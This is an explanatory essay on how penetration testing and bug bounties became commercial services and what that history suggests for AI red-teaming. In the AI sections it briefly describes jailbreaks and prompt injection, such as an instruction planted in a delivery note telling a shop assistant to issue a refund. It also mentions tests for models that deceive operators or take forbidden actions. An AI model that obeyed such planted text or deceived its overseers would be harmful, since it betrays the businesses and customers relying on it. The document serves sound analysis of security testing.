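# The commercialization of penetration testing and bug bounties as a precedent for AI red-teaming

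## What penetration tests, bug bounties and AI red-teaming are

A penetration test is an authorized, time-limited attempt to break into a computer system, ending in a report of the weaknesses found. The tester looks for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to do something the owner forbids, such as reading other customers' records. A bug bounty is a standing offer by the owner to pay outsiders for each valid, previously unknown vulnerability they report. AI red-teaming applies the idea to AI systems such as chatbots, which testers try to make fail or cause harm in order to find their weaknesses. Companies sell all three as services.

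### One penetration test

The PCI Security Standards Council writes the security rules for businesses that take payment cards. Its *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) includes a worked example about Green Clothing, a retailer with six shops and a head office. Each shop has two networks. One holds two tills and the server that sends card details off for approval. The other holds the manager's workstation and the security-camera server. A firewall, which filters traffic between networks, should keep the second network from reaching the tills.

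Tester and client first agree on the scope, which is the set of systems the tester may attack. After reviewing the network diagram, recent scan results and the last test report, they choose the internet-facing addresses of all six shops and the internal networks of two. They include only two internal networks because the shops have identical configurations, so a flaw in one presumably exists in the rest. They also define success as getting into the card network and reading card data. A test is white-box if the tester starts with full information, grey-box if the information is partial, and black-box if there is none. The council sees little value in black-box tests for its purposes, since the client pays for time the tester spends discovering what the client could have explained.

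Before any attack, the tester and the client agree in writing on rules of engagement. These set the hours of testing, how far the tester may exploit a flaw, how to handle any sensitive data, and what to do if the tester finds a real intruder. This agreement authorizes the testing, which would be a crime in most countries without permission. In another of the council's cases, an online clothing seller wants testing outside peak hours, a warning before any attack code runs, and a list at the end of each day of the accounts the tester created and the orders that went through.

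The testers then begin reconnaissance. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards institute, calls this phase discovery. Testers collect network addresses, staff names and software versions, then compare what they have found with databases of known flaws. In the attack phase, they try to use those flaws. A successful attack often reveals more systems, so the testers return to discovery and repeat the process. In most tests, they look for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would.

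The tester finds such a combination at Green Clothing. Testing from the internet reveals nothing of note. Inside a shop, however, the firewall lets all traffic through from the general network to the tills, and an application on the till server still accepts its default username and password, which give the tester administrator access. Anyone with access to the manager's workstation could have reached the card server and taken control of it.

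The tester's report should cover what was in scope, the methods, any restrictions on the work, and each finding with its severity. To rate severity, testers usually start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that scores a flaw from 0 to 10. After Green Clothing fixes both problems, the tester checks the fixes and updates the report to show that the problems are fixed.

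A company can get a clean report while serious security problems remain. At the online clothing seller, the tester also finds that an attacker could stall the site with deliberately slow requests, and that the backup site lacks intrusion prevention. The PCI Security Standards Council describes both as serious issues for a retailer, but the seller can get its clean report without fixing either because neither affects card data.

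The buyer is normally the system's owner. In Britain, for instance, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a testing scheme for government departments, other public bodies and critical infrastructure. The NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* compares the scheme to a doctor's health check. The test report goes to the owner, and perhaps to an assessor who has asked for it, but the public rarely sees any of it.

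### Scans and red-team exercises

A vulnerability scan is a cheaper product that buyers often confuse with a penetration test. Scanning software checks each machine for known flaws, typically in seconds or minutes, and produces a ranked list that often includes many false alarms. According to NIST, a scanner checks only whether a flaw might exist, while a tester exploits it to confirm that it does. A penetration test may take days or weeks. The card industry wants scans at least quarterly and penetration tests at least annually, and the council's guidance says that running an automated tool does not by itself count as a penetration test. The confusion has been persistent enough that *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a set of slides Holloway and Bloomfield prepared for the council, includes the answer "No, it is not" to the question of whether a penetration test is a scan.

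A red-team exercise tests the defenders as well as the machines. The team imitates a particular kind of adversary to see whether the defenders notice and how they respond. Penetration testers often ask the client to stop its intrusion-prevention system from interfering, because they want to know whether the software underneath is secure. A red team also tests that system and the people watching it.

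In early 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran an exercise of this kind against a federal agency, unannounced and imitating a hostile state. The agency's defenders did not detect it for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. Although the red team told a few trusted contacts about the unpatched device it had used to get in, the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch. Private clients have little reason to let testers publish an account of such an operation, but CISA published one without naming the agency. It did the same in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), after an assessment that a critical infrastructure operator had requested.

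### One bounty report

A client pays a penetration tester for time worked, but pays a bounty hunter only after accepting a finding. HackerOne is a bounty platform, a company that runs bounties for many clients and connects them with researchers. GitLab, whose software programmers use to store and manage code, gives its security staff a runbook called *HackerOne Process* for handling bounty hunters' findings.

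The researcher submits a report through the platform, with steps to reproduce the flaw and an account of what an attacker could gain. HackerOne's staff triage the report by deciding whether it is valid, new and serious. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* gives a provisional figure of two to four business days for this. A GitLab engineer then reviews the result, calculates a CVSS score, opens a confidential ticket with a due date for the developers, and marks the report as triaged.

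GitLab normally pays part of the bounty at that point for anything above low severity. Colleagues approve the full sum with thumbs-up emojis on an internal note, one for low and medium severity and two for high and critical. GitLab pays the rest when the fix ships or 30 days after triage, whichever comes first. It can publish the details 90 days after the patch. Other clients pay on different schedules. Bugcrowd, a rival platform, tells clients in *Assigning Submission Statuses* to pay once they accept a flaw as valid, before they have fixed it.

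In one example from the top end of the scale, a researcher reported on 20 December 2023 that an attacker could take over GitLab accounts through the password-reset function, with no action by the account's owner. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0 and earned $35,000, and the report became public in February 2025, according to Nagaraj's personal blog post *$35,000 Bounty*. SC Media's *GitLab vulnerability risks account takeover via simple password reset* adds that GitLab credited a user called asterion04 and had detected no attacks using the flaw on its own hosted services.

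Most ways of closing a report bring no money. HackerOne's *Report States* lists five. "Resolved" adds seven points to the researcher's reputation on the platform, "informative" changes nothing, "not applicable" subtracts five points and "spam" subtracts ten. The fifth, "duplicate", means that someone else reported the flaw first, so even a researcher who found a real and serious flaw gets at best a couple of points.

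A bug bounty gives the client a stream of separate findings but no record of what researchers examined, so a month with few reports could mean that the software is sound or that researchers lost interest. The client largely controls what becomes public. It can forbid disclosure, require its consent, or let resolved reports become public after 30 days unless it objects. The platform can permanently ban a researcher who threatens to publish a finding to get a bigger payment.

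### Testing an AI product

"AI red-teaming" refers to two services with different buyers. Companies that have built a product around an AI model buy tests of that product. Frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, arrange tests of the models themselves.

Suppose an online shop adds an assistant to its website that runs on another company's model and can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop hires HackerOne, one of several firms that now test such systems. Bozdemir's *How to Choose the Right AI Testing Approach* distinguishes two services HackerOne offers for this kind of product: AI penetration testing, which works through a checklist, and AI red-teaming, in which testers invent realistic misuse that a checklist would miss. This is a vendor's page, so it is good evidence of what is for sale but weaker evidence of what clients get.

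Scoping covers the model, the data it can read and the actions it can take. It also has to settle what counts as a failure, which was easy with a till but is less clear when an assistant insults a customer or misstates the returns policy. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to work out at this stage what each AI component is worth to the business and how likely an attack on it is. It recommends bringing in psychologists when the concern is harm to users' mental health, and protecting testers, who may have to read a lot of disturbing output.

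The testers then learn how the assistant behaves and which tools it can call, and begin the attack. They try jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, often spread over a long conversation. They also try prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the assistant will read as it works, such as a line in a delivery note telling it to refund the order in full. They check whether it will reveal another customer's address, and whether other software acts on its output without checking it. Because the same input can produce different answers, a careful tester repeats each attack, even after a refusal, and records how often it works.

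The shop, but not its customers, receives a report of validated failures in order of priority. For a larger client, the report may also compare the findings with a regulation such as the EU AI Act. The shop can reliably fix some failures, for example by requiring a human to approve large refunds, but if it only blocks the particular sentence that fooled the assistant, attackers can still try paraphrases. Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, whereas changing a few lines of code often fixes an ordinary software flaw. The retest can therefore show little more than that some attacks have become harder.

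Real engagements may be less orderly. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of published work by both kinds of red team. None of the 99 AI papers described a pre-engagement stage, where client and tester would agree on scope and rules, and no attack on an AI component appeared in the 69 cybersecurity papers. Research papers are a poor guide to commercial contracts, which presumably do have a scope, but these omissions suggest that the two trades had little contact. There is still disagreement about whether they should be one trade.

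### Testing a frontier model

The shop wanted to know whether its assistant would embarrass it or give away money, whereas a frontier developer has to ask how its model could be misused. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give someone substantial help in causing serious harm, such as with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Related tests examine the model's own behavior, such as whether it deceives its operators or takes actions they have forbidden. In these tests the model itself is the suspected adversary, and the closest equivalent in ordinary security is a disloyal employee.

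The developer gives the testers access to the model, ideally before release and sometimes without the usual safeguards, since refusals would hide what the model can do. The testers can't build a real weapon as a test, so they use substitutes. For cyberattacks, they can have the model attack a practice network. For biology, they can use questions and planning tasks written by virologists, or compare how people perform with and without the model. They then judge how capable the model is, often against a threshold at which the developer has promised stronger protections.

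The developer gets an estimate of the model's ability, and there may be nothing to patch. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard, because clumsy prompts or rushed testing also produce low scores, and outsiders can't tell the difference.

The developer usually chooses the testers and decides what they may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers who give more access generally do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that do this kind of testing and would gain from the stricter auditing it proposes, though their work also puts them in a good position to know how access works. The public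 gets whatever summary the developer releases, and seldom learns the exact conditions of a test or whether someone softened or withheld an unwelcome finding.

A buyer of any of these tests has trouble judging the work, even afterwards. A short list of findings can mean that the system is sound or that the tester gave up early. The US government's catalog of security controls, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, lists time, resources and skills among the limits on a penetration test, and all three cost the seller money. Some buyers may not mind a weak test, because they mainly want to show that they have met a requirement, whatever the tester finds. This is called a checkbox test, and Brundage and colleagues already worry that frontier auditing could decay into a "checkbox exercise". Security firms have sold tests under these conditions for decades, so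 their record may help predict how good AI testing will be if it is sold the same way.

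## How hackers became paid consultants

The US military was breaking into its own computers to test them long before anyone sold the service. In the 1960s, computers began to serve many people at once through separate terminals, so one user's secret files could sit in the same memory as another user's program. The armed forces needed to know whether someone without clearance could read those files. The Rand Corporation, a research institute, tested some early systems for the government by trying to get around their controls, as MacKenzie and Pottinger recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997). By the early 1970s the Air Force was using "tiger teams" to attack systems that their makers or users believed to be secure.

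In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) described tests he took part in as an Air Force officer. The team logged in as an ordinary user with limited access and tried to reach the rest of the system. It found serious weaknesses within hours or days every time. One IBM machine held sensitive files on the Air Force's choice of suppliers. When the testers requested the password file by name, the machine printed everyone's passwords without keeping a record. Honeywell's Multics had the best security design the team came across, but the testers hid a secret way in, fewer than 10 instructions among 100,000, in the company's master copy. Honeywell couldn't find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked, and copies went out to every site that used Multics. Honeywell later built a version that corrected the flaws the team had reported, but the team got in again through a new flaw that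 the corrections had created.

Tiger teams had nothing to sell, but Schell used their break-ins to argue that patching would never be enough and that the military should instead build systems around a small core of software that experts could verify. A panel under the consultant James Anderson had reached much the same conclusion in 1972, though Schell had commissioned that panel. Even so, his examples are specific enough to be persuasive. In one, supporters of a new command system assured its users that it would be secure because the contract required it, but the tiger team judged it beyond practical repair. Commercial testers later sold the same method to one client at a time as a service that produced a list of things to fix, the use of testing in which Schell had the least faith.

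### Bugtraq and full disclosure

Many of the people who later sold their hacking skills had learned them as hobbyists, without asking permission. In the 1980s they traded methods on dial-in bulletin boards and mostly kept discoveries among friends. Hackers whom Fisher interviewed for *We Got to Be Cool About This* (2018) said that at one regular gathering in a Boston bar, anyone who brought an exploit (a working way to use a flaw) got a free round of drinks.

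The main history of how hackers became respectable is Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), which draws on dozens of interviews and on archives from the 1990s. Its abridged version, *From subversives to CEOs*, begins with Scott Chasin, who started the public mailing list Bugtraq in November 1993. Until then, someone who found a flaw could report it to CERT, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, and wait for an advisory that might leave out the useful details. On Bugtraq, anyone could post the details at once, and people with NASA email addresses argued with people whose addresses ended in crimelab.com. The list had no moderator until June 1995, when Chasin lost patience with the noise.

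Bugtraq became the center of a movement for full disclosure, the practice of publishing flaws, often with enough detail to exploit them. Its supporters argued that attackers already knew about many of these flaws, so secrecy mostly hid them from system administrators. They also thought vendors would fix flaws faster if customers knew about them.

Vendors replied that publication helped attackers, and some critics called the pressure a form of extortion. Vendors also tended to deny there was a problem. In 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords from a Windows NT machine. Microsoft said this was "not a security flaw" and advised customers to protect their administrator accounts.

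The denials were often weak, but the worry about helping attackers was reasonable. In *Security Disclosures*, the security engineer Brian Martin (2000) wrote that critics had claimed for months, with little proof, that published exploits were supplying "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who use other people's tools. He then cited data that supported the critics, from Bugtraq's archive and the records of Attrition, a website that tracked such attacks.

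Goerzen and Coleman identify two ways hackers made themselves employable. The first was full disclosure. Administrators and academics could check the technical work in a Bugtraq post, and some hackers began signing posts with their real names so that employers could find them. The second was publicity. Hackers courted journalists, staged stunts and popularized the terms "black hat" for those who broke the law, "white hat" for those who worked within it, and "gray hat" for those in between. Much of the publicity embarrassed Microsoft. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft later hired some of the hackers' circle.

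Adam Shostack, who was present for much of this, thinks the study captures it well, as he wrote in a blog post also titled *Wearing Many Hats*. It is harder to say how much the hackers' own efforts mattered. The dot-com boom and then the attacks of September 11, 2001 increased demand for anyone who could test a network, and people who built careers on that demand may well credit their own efforts for their success. Goerzen and Coleman argue that without the hackers' earlier work, employers might not have treated them as credible experts when demand rose.

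### The L0pht

The best-documented case is the L0pht (pronounced "loft"), a Boston group whose members still mostly go by their hacker names. It began in 1992, when two couples rented a loft for storage and hat-making. Count Zero and Brian Oblivion had filled their apartments with old computers from the MIT flea market, and their wives were making hats in the remaining space. When the hat business closed, the men needed more people to share the rent. One recruit, Kingpin, was still in high school. His parents paid his share, about $50 a month, because they thought the place would keep him out of trouble after his arrest that year.

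The group sold T-shirts and $10 email accounts before it had a real product. Mudge (Peiter Zatko) handled security at an engineering firm that had begun to install Windows, and he could not check whether its Windows passwords were strong. He wrote a password-cracking program in about a day. The group sold it as L0phtCrack for around $20 to buyers of any size, and Mudge thinks the entire Air Force got a license for that price. A later version with a graphical display sold well, partly because it looked good in demonstrations. Administrators used the program to find weak passwords, but other people could use it to steal passwords.

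The L0pht also published advisories about flaws. *Microsoft Was Freaking Out* (Fisher, 2018) gives the members' account of one about Internet Explorer 4, which a hacker called Dildog published with the exploit. Microsoft eventually wrote to propose that the group send it such findings first, wait for a patch, and then publish. The members decided this was "not a bad idea", and vendors and researchers now call the arrangement coordinated disclosure. Another member, Silicosis, recalls that the L0pht always waited for a patch, but the Internet Explorer case doesn't fit that. The members were recalling these events some twenty years later.

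Count Zero preferred the group with "no clearly defined purpose" and left as it became more businesslike. The others moved to a bigger space and took on consulting work.

On May 19, 1998, seven members of the L0pht testified before a US Senate committee, in suits and under their hacker names. Mudge told the senators that any one of them could take down the internet in 30 minutes. According to Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2018), the third part of the same oral history, his testimony drew on a flaw in the protocol that networks use to direct traffic to one another. The vendors had already patched it, but the press didn't know that. Senator Fred Thompson said something would have to be done. The hearing made the L0pht famous, but *A Disaster Foretold* (2015) describes what followed as a missed opportunity, with insecurity still rampant 17 years later.

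The L0pht's members now wanted salaries, so they needed an investor or a buyer. While they were negotiating with a firm called Cambridge Technology Partners, Mudge proposed a penetration test of the firm to show it what it would be getting. After the firm signed the legal agreements, Kingpin tried the password 1234 on the executives' voicemail and got into the account of the vice-president leading the negotiations. The group listened to him discuss how much the firm would pay and which members it didn't much want, and bargained accordingly. When the L0pht presented its findings, the executives realized within minutes what had happened, and the deal fell through.

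In January 2000 the L0pht merged with @stake, a new venture-backed security consultancy. Some hackers called it selling out. In its announcement, which Duke of URL quoted in *L0pht Gives FAQ of @Stake Merger*, the group promised to keep publishing its findings in the manner of Consumer Reports, the American magazine that tests products for buyers.

The members still disagree about whether the merger was a mistake. In the last part of Decipher's oral history, Mudge compares the old L0pht to a garage band that could either stay known only on its own block or accept a slightly watered-down message and a much larger audience. Weld Pond (Chris Wysopal) says they wanted full-time pay for doing exactly what they had done before, which may have been wishful thinking at a time when hardly anyone paid for research. Kingpin found that @stake had little idea how to make money from his hardware work.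 The investors brought in a chief executive who fired Space Rogue, another member, and Kingpin regrets that the rest did not fight it. "We went in as a group, and left as individuals," he says. Space Rogue says of the @stake period that "it all went to shit". The members' judgments roughly match how each man fared. Katie Moussouris, a friend of the group who later worked at @stake, understands the grief over a lost craft but also sees the careers that paid hacking has opened to many people.

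Symantec, a large security-software company, later bought @stake, and @stake's former chairman went on to become chief executive of In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves US intelligence agencies (In-Q-Tel, 2006).

### The dismissal of Dan Geer

The promise to publish like Consumer Reports was tested in September 2003. Dan Geer, @stake's chief technology officer, was the lead author of a report arguing that Microsoft's dominance had made everyone less safe, because a single attack could work on nearly every computer. Microsoft was an @stake client. The report came out on September 24, and the next day @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there.

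@stake said that Geer's last day had been Tuesday, before publication. That is hard to reconcile with its chief executive James Mobley's account in Verton's *Sidebar* (2003). Mobley said he had told Geer, in a phone call after the report's release, that @stake no longer needed him. The company also told Bridis (2003), in *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism*, that it had not sanctioned Geer's work on the report and did not share its opinions. An unnamed @stake official told Computerworld, in an article excerpted in Stormwalker's *More on Dan Geer* (2003), that Geer should have known Microsoft was a client. The official called the firing "a matter of ethics and respect for clients" and said the report's content was not the issue.

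Wysopal, formerly known as Weld Pond, was by then @stake's director of research and criticized the report on the company's behalf. He agreed that software diversity was a sound principle but thought the report was one-sided. He also complained that Geer had presented his own views as the company's consensus. Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*, reports that Geer had told journalists the opinions were his own.

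@stake almost certainly dismissed Geer over the report, and at least one official gave the client relationship as the reason. Nobody has shown that Microsoft asked for the dismissal, and both companies denied that it did. In Fisher's *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (2003), Geer said that Microsoft's role would be "forever impossible to ascertain" and that a powerful client may not need to ask. That can't be tested, but the firing could affect other researchers whether or not it was true of Microsoft. Some told Fisher (2003), in *Firing Spurs Unease*, that the firing could make it harder to speak their minds. Geer had already asked nine academics to sign the report, and he said all had declined because it was too controversial for someone in their position. A company that tests AI models for a handful of frontier developers has even fewer clients it can risk offending.

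### Hackers who refused

Some hackers rejected the new profession. In *Hacking Security*, Goerzen and Coleman describe an early-2000s movement called anti-security, whose members thought that only the underground should know about exploits. They saw public disclosure as a gift to the security industry. Some of them took up "Project Mayhem", a campaign of breaking into white-hat professionals' computers. The professionals came to treat being hacked as a rite of passage.

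Anti-security was elitist and did nothing to slow the industry, but part of its suspicion proved fair. A tester who makes a client's systems safer also supports whatever the client uses them for. Around 2010, related groups began stealing and publishing documents from companies and governments, complaining that security skills were being used for surveillance. By then, some private firms were suspected of selling governments hacking tools for use against dissidents.

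Conservatives in the security trade objected to hackers turning professional. Marcus Ranum (2000) was distressed that so many security professionals had started as black hats and then "gone legit".

### What a contract changed

A hacker who found a flaw in the mid-1990s decided whom to tell and when, but might be prosecuted for how he found it. Under a penetration-testing contract, the client's permission makes the break-in lawful. In return, the tester usually promises confidentiality and hands over the findings as the client's property.

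A test report explains how to break into the client, so publishing it before the flaws are fixed would be reckless. But the duty of confidentiality usually continues after the flaws are fixed, and a flaw in widely used software may matter just as much to thousands of other companies that never see the report. After a conference debate with researchers and software companies, the lawyer Jennifer Granick concluded that more commercialization meant more private control over information about flaws, and that this was bad for security.

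The permission also depends on the authority of whoever gives it. In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire to test the security of its buildings and computers. Two Coalfire employees, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, broke into the Dallas County Courthouse one night that September. They say in their *Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the contract authorized physical testing at five locations.

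According to their lawyer's statement, Diaz's *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026), six law enforcement officers confirmed the men's story and told them they were free to go. The county still arrested and jailed them. The authorities first charged them with third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools, but had dropped every charge by early 2020, according to Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020). The article attributes the incident to a miscommunication between the state's courts and local police. The men had permission from a state body, but it did not protect them because the county did not know about it.

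De Mercurio and Wynn sued for wrongful arrest and defamation. In January 2026, more than six years after the arrests, they settled for $600,000, as Goodin reported in *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security* (2026). The two men say the settlement confirms their work was lawful, but a settlement isn't a court ruling. Still, the sum suggests that the county doubted it would win. Researchers who test systems without a contract are in a weaker position, and the industry has had to seek legal protection for them separately.

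The contract worked for most testers most of the time. They could earn a salary for what had once brought Kingpin a visit from the police. They could also see more than outsiders on Bugtraq could, as when Microsoft let @stake examine some of its software blueprints. The profession was also open to people the underground had not always welcomed. Moussouris had joined the Boston bulletin board at 15, found some of its users unfriendly, and kept going to meetings anyway. She and Window Snyder, a former @stake employee whom Microsoft hired, went on to shape how large institutions deal with hackers.

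The main losses were public information and hackers' willingness to embarrass a vendor that might become a client. Goerzen and Coleman call this losing an "oppositional edge". But it is easy to overrate what came before. The Pentagon's first major report on these problems, in 1970, was secret, and so were the exploits that earned hackers free drinks in Boston. Open publication flourished for only a few years, and it gave working attacks to people who misused them. It also didn't pay well enough for the L0pht to put all its members on salary, even after the Senate hearing.

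Consulting gave hackers an income because clients paid to learn about their own systems. But it gave people little reason to spend months looking for flaws in widely used software, which was the work the L0pht had wanted @stake to fund. Buyers who paid for individual flaws later funded that work.

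## How software flaws acquired prices and a marketplace

The first bug bounty for security flaws began in 1995, when Netscape offered cash and merchandise to people who reported flaws in a test version of its web browser. In a 1983 stunt, a company called Hunter & Ready had promised a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its new operating system, according to Duo Security's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, the first part of an oral history of bounties. Few companies copied either offer.

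Mozilla, which inherited Netscape's browser, began paying $500 for critical flaws in 2004. Its staff argued over why it should pay people who found flaws when it paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote features. Lucas Adamski, its director of security engineering, thought flaws were different because they already had buyers on the black market.

### Brokers and a failed strike

By then the security firm iDefense was already a regular buyer, having started in 2002 to buy flaws from whoever found them. It reported each one to the software's maker and gave its subscribers early warning, so their fees paid for the research. To find sellers, the firm searched the archives of Bugtraq and wrote to people who had posted there. One of them, Pedram Amini, was in his last year of college. He asked who would be checking the submissions, and iDefense gave him the job because nobody was doing it. Some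 early submissions were plainly jokes, but iDefense paid for them anyway to show researchers that it was serious.

The security company TippingPoint followed with its Zero Day Initiative in 2005. A zero-day is a flaw that has no patch yet. For each submission, the staff had to install the software, reproduce the problem, work out its cause, check that an attacker could use it, and suggest a price.

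In 2007 the organizer of CanSecWest, a security conference in Vancouver, was angry with Apple's lawyers and offered a MacBook to the first person who could hack it. Dino Dai Zovi, who found the winning flaw, says he did it to show off. The Zero Day Initiative then offered him $10,000 for the details. The contest, Pwn2Own, became an annual event. Charlie Miller once prepared two attacks on Apple's browser for the contest, then learned a week beforehand that each contestant could win only once. He could have reported the flaw behind the second attack to Apple, but "there wasn't much to get out of that," so he kept it to himself and won with it the next year.

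At CanSecWest in 2009, Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a cardboard sign reading "No More Free Bugs" while Miller argued at the microphone that software companies paid employees for work that outsiders were doing for nothing. Some people called the three extortionists. Miller says many researchers he knew did stop reporting flaws, but after about nine months he decided the protest had failed. Customers judged software partly by how often it needed patches, so the drop in reports made the companies' products look more secure and put little pressure on them to pay.

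### Software makers start paying

Google began paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010 and extended the offer to its websites that November. Chris Evans, who led Chrome's security, recalls in Duo Security's *Uprising in the Valley* that the hardest part was working out how a large corporation could pay individuals. Google let researchers publish what they found. "Money wasn't used to buy silence," Evans says. Google also paid $5,000 for a flaw in Microsoft's Windows, because a researcher had used it as one step in an attack on Chrome.

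Facebook followed with its own bounty in 2011. It had been buying a penetration test every week, and 52 tests in a year had found about 80 flaws. The bounty opened on a Friday, and by Monday morning Facebook had some 300 confirmed flaws. These figures come from Alex Rice, who worked on both efforts and later co-founded the bounty company HackerOne, which gave him a commercial reason to promote bounties. The figures also don't measure how serious the flaws were, and outsiders had probably known about some of the first weekend's flaws for some time. Even so, the gap is large, and Facebook had been confident that its weekly tests left little to find.

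Microsoft resisted paying for flaws for longer. In 2008 one of its executives said publicly that the company would never do so as long as he worked there. Katie Moussouris, by then at Microsoft, first persuaded the company to offer a $200,000 prize for new defenses. When colleagues suggested halving it, she pointed out that marketing spent more than $100,000 on a single party. Microsoft's bounties began in 2013 but didn't cover Windows at first. She thought one common type of Windows flaw would bankrupt the program.

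The US Department of Defense announced its first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, on March 2, 2016. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) called the Pentagon "one of the most paranoid organizations in the world" and suggested that its example might set a standard. Apple started a bounty the same year, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have since started their own. Google paid $17 million to more than 700 people in 2025, according to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an economic analysis of bounties.

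### Exploit brokers

Other buyers don't want the flaw fixed. Exploit brokers buy ways of breaking into software and resell them to customers, such as governments, that want to use them. A patch would make the purchase worthless, so the seller must keep the flaw secret from the software's maker.

Brokers pay far more than bounty programs. By late 2015 hackers were claiming a $1 million reward for an attack on the iPhone's operating system, when Apple paid nothing. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, say that brokers' offers tend to be orders of magnitude higher than bounties, though for a much narrower set of flaws. Part of the difference, according to Adamski, is that a bounty program will accept a description of the flaw, whereas the underground buyers he had in mind wanted a working attack and exclusive use of it. Building a reliable attack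 can take far longer than finding the flaw.

A bounty can therefore compete without matching the broker's price. It requires less work and carries less legal risk, and the researcher may get public credit. Dai Zovi also advises against selling to criminals because "they kill people." Buyers also can't count on being the only ones who know about a flaw. Amini remembers three researchers in different parts of the world sending in the same flaw at about the same time. When one finder reports a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, anyone who bought the flaw for an attack loses the investment.

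*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models this competition mathematically. A company and a crowd of hackers race to find one flaw, and each party's chance of finding it first depends on its share of the total effort. Hackers differ in how much they could gain by misusing the flaw. Those who would gain less from an attack than from the bounty choose the bounty, while the others still attack. In the model, a bounty improves security overall, but it can make the remaining attackers try harder because they have more rivals. The model covers a single company with a single flaw, so it is more useful for understanding incentives than for setting a price.

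HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes another model, developed with MIT and Harvard researchers. It concludes that price alone doesn't control the market, and that better tools for finding flaws would use up attackers' stock of zero-days more efficiently. A bounty platform is a surprising source for this conclusion, which makes it a little more credible. Moussouris similarly argues that higher rewards don't make anyone learn faster, and she puts the number of people who can find the most valuable flaws at a few thousand worldwide.

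### How a platform works

In 2012 Casey Ellis, who ran an Australian security business, visited penetration-testing clients in Melbourne. They had all read about Google's and Facebook's bounties, and he asked why they didn't invite anyone on the internet to hack them. They said they didn't trust hackers, couldn't handle that much correspondence and didn't know how to pay someone in Uzbekistan. On the flight home he decided to sell a solution to those problems, and he registered the name Bugcrowd that night. Frustration also led three Dutch penetration testers to found HackerOne with Rice. They had found a flaw in all 100 Silicon Valley companies they tested, but had trouble getting the companies to listen.

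In *The platformization of cybersecurity*, Plantin and Hurel (2025) interviewed 13 people who manage companies' bounty programs. The company first decides the scope, which in a bounty also covers the kinds of flaw it will pay for. It also sets a price for each level of severity. The platform only advises on these decisions.

The client then chooses who may take part. Anyone with an account can join a public program. For a private one, the platform invites people from its database, sometimes with extra conditions such as living in the United States. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) reports that 79% of HackerOne's programs were private when the company last gave figures. Public programs attracted 3.5 times as many hackers but roughly ten times as many invalid reports. Synack, a smaller platform, asks for a resumé before it lets anyone join.

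The platform's staff can triage incoming reports for an additional fee. The triagers' severity rating determines the price, so they in effect propose the researcher's pay, although the client makes the final decision. One manager had to teach the platform's triagers to treat researchers more respectfully, because an insulted researcher may take the next flaw elsewhere. The platform also makes the payment and handles foreign currencies and taxes.

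The client's manager still has to find whoever is responsible for the faulty software and persuade them to fix it. One manager compared this to telling colleagues "they have an ugly baby." Another had to fight the company's developers for a promise to respond within 90 days.

The last step is publication. In a public program, the researcher and the client usually negotiate the timing. Some researchers begin by threatening to publish in 90 days, and some managers ask to see the blog post first and suggest changes. In a private program, the researcher has most likely signed a non-disclosure agreement. Four in five programs are private, so the usual terms are very different from Google's original offer and bring back the confidentiality that penetration testers had accepted in their contracts.

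Researchers generally can't bargain over these terms. *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* describes them as form contracts through which industry has built its own legal regime for security research, while legislators and courts still struggle with vague hacking laws. According to *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad et al., 2023), the platform can mediate if a researcher disputes a decision, but it generally can't overrule the client. The client also pays the platform.

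### Working for bounties

For *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens (2022) interviewed bounty hunters and describe their work as piecework. Companies pay for each flaw, on terms that vary by company, and offer none of the job security or access that their own security staff have. Ellis and Stevens argue that badly designed bounties can "perpetuate a world full of bugs", because a company can keep releasing unfinished software and leave workers without job security to find the problems.

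Akgul and colleagues asked 56 bug bounty hunters to list what mattered to them, then had 159 rate the items, and interviewed 24. The biggest complaints were slow or missing replies and payments lower than expected. Duplicate reports, which usually earn nothing, ranked somewhat lower. The longer a company takes to fix a flaw, the more hunters will find it again, and six interviewees blamed duplicates on slow fixes. Since the company pays only the first finder, it loses little by being slow, apart from the risk of an attack.

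Five hunters thought companies might trick them to avoid paying, for example by fixing the flaw, lowering its severity rating and then no longer replying. These accusations come from one side of a dispute, and outsiders have no good way to check them. But two hunters said they might not report a potential flaw if they expected an argument about scope, and another said frustration made exploiting flaws more attractive.

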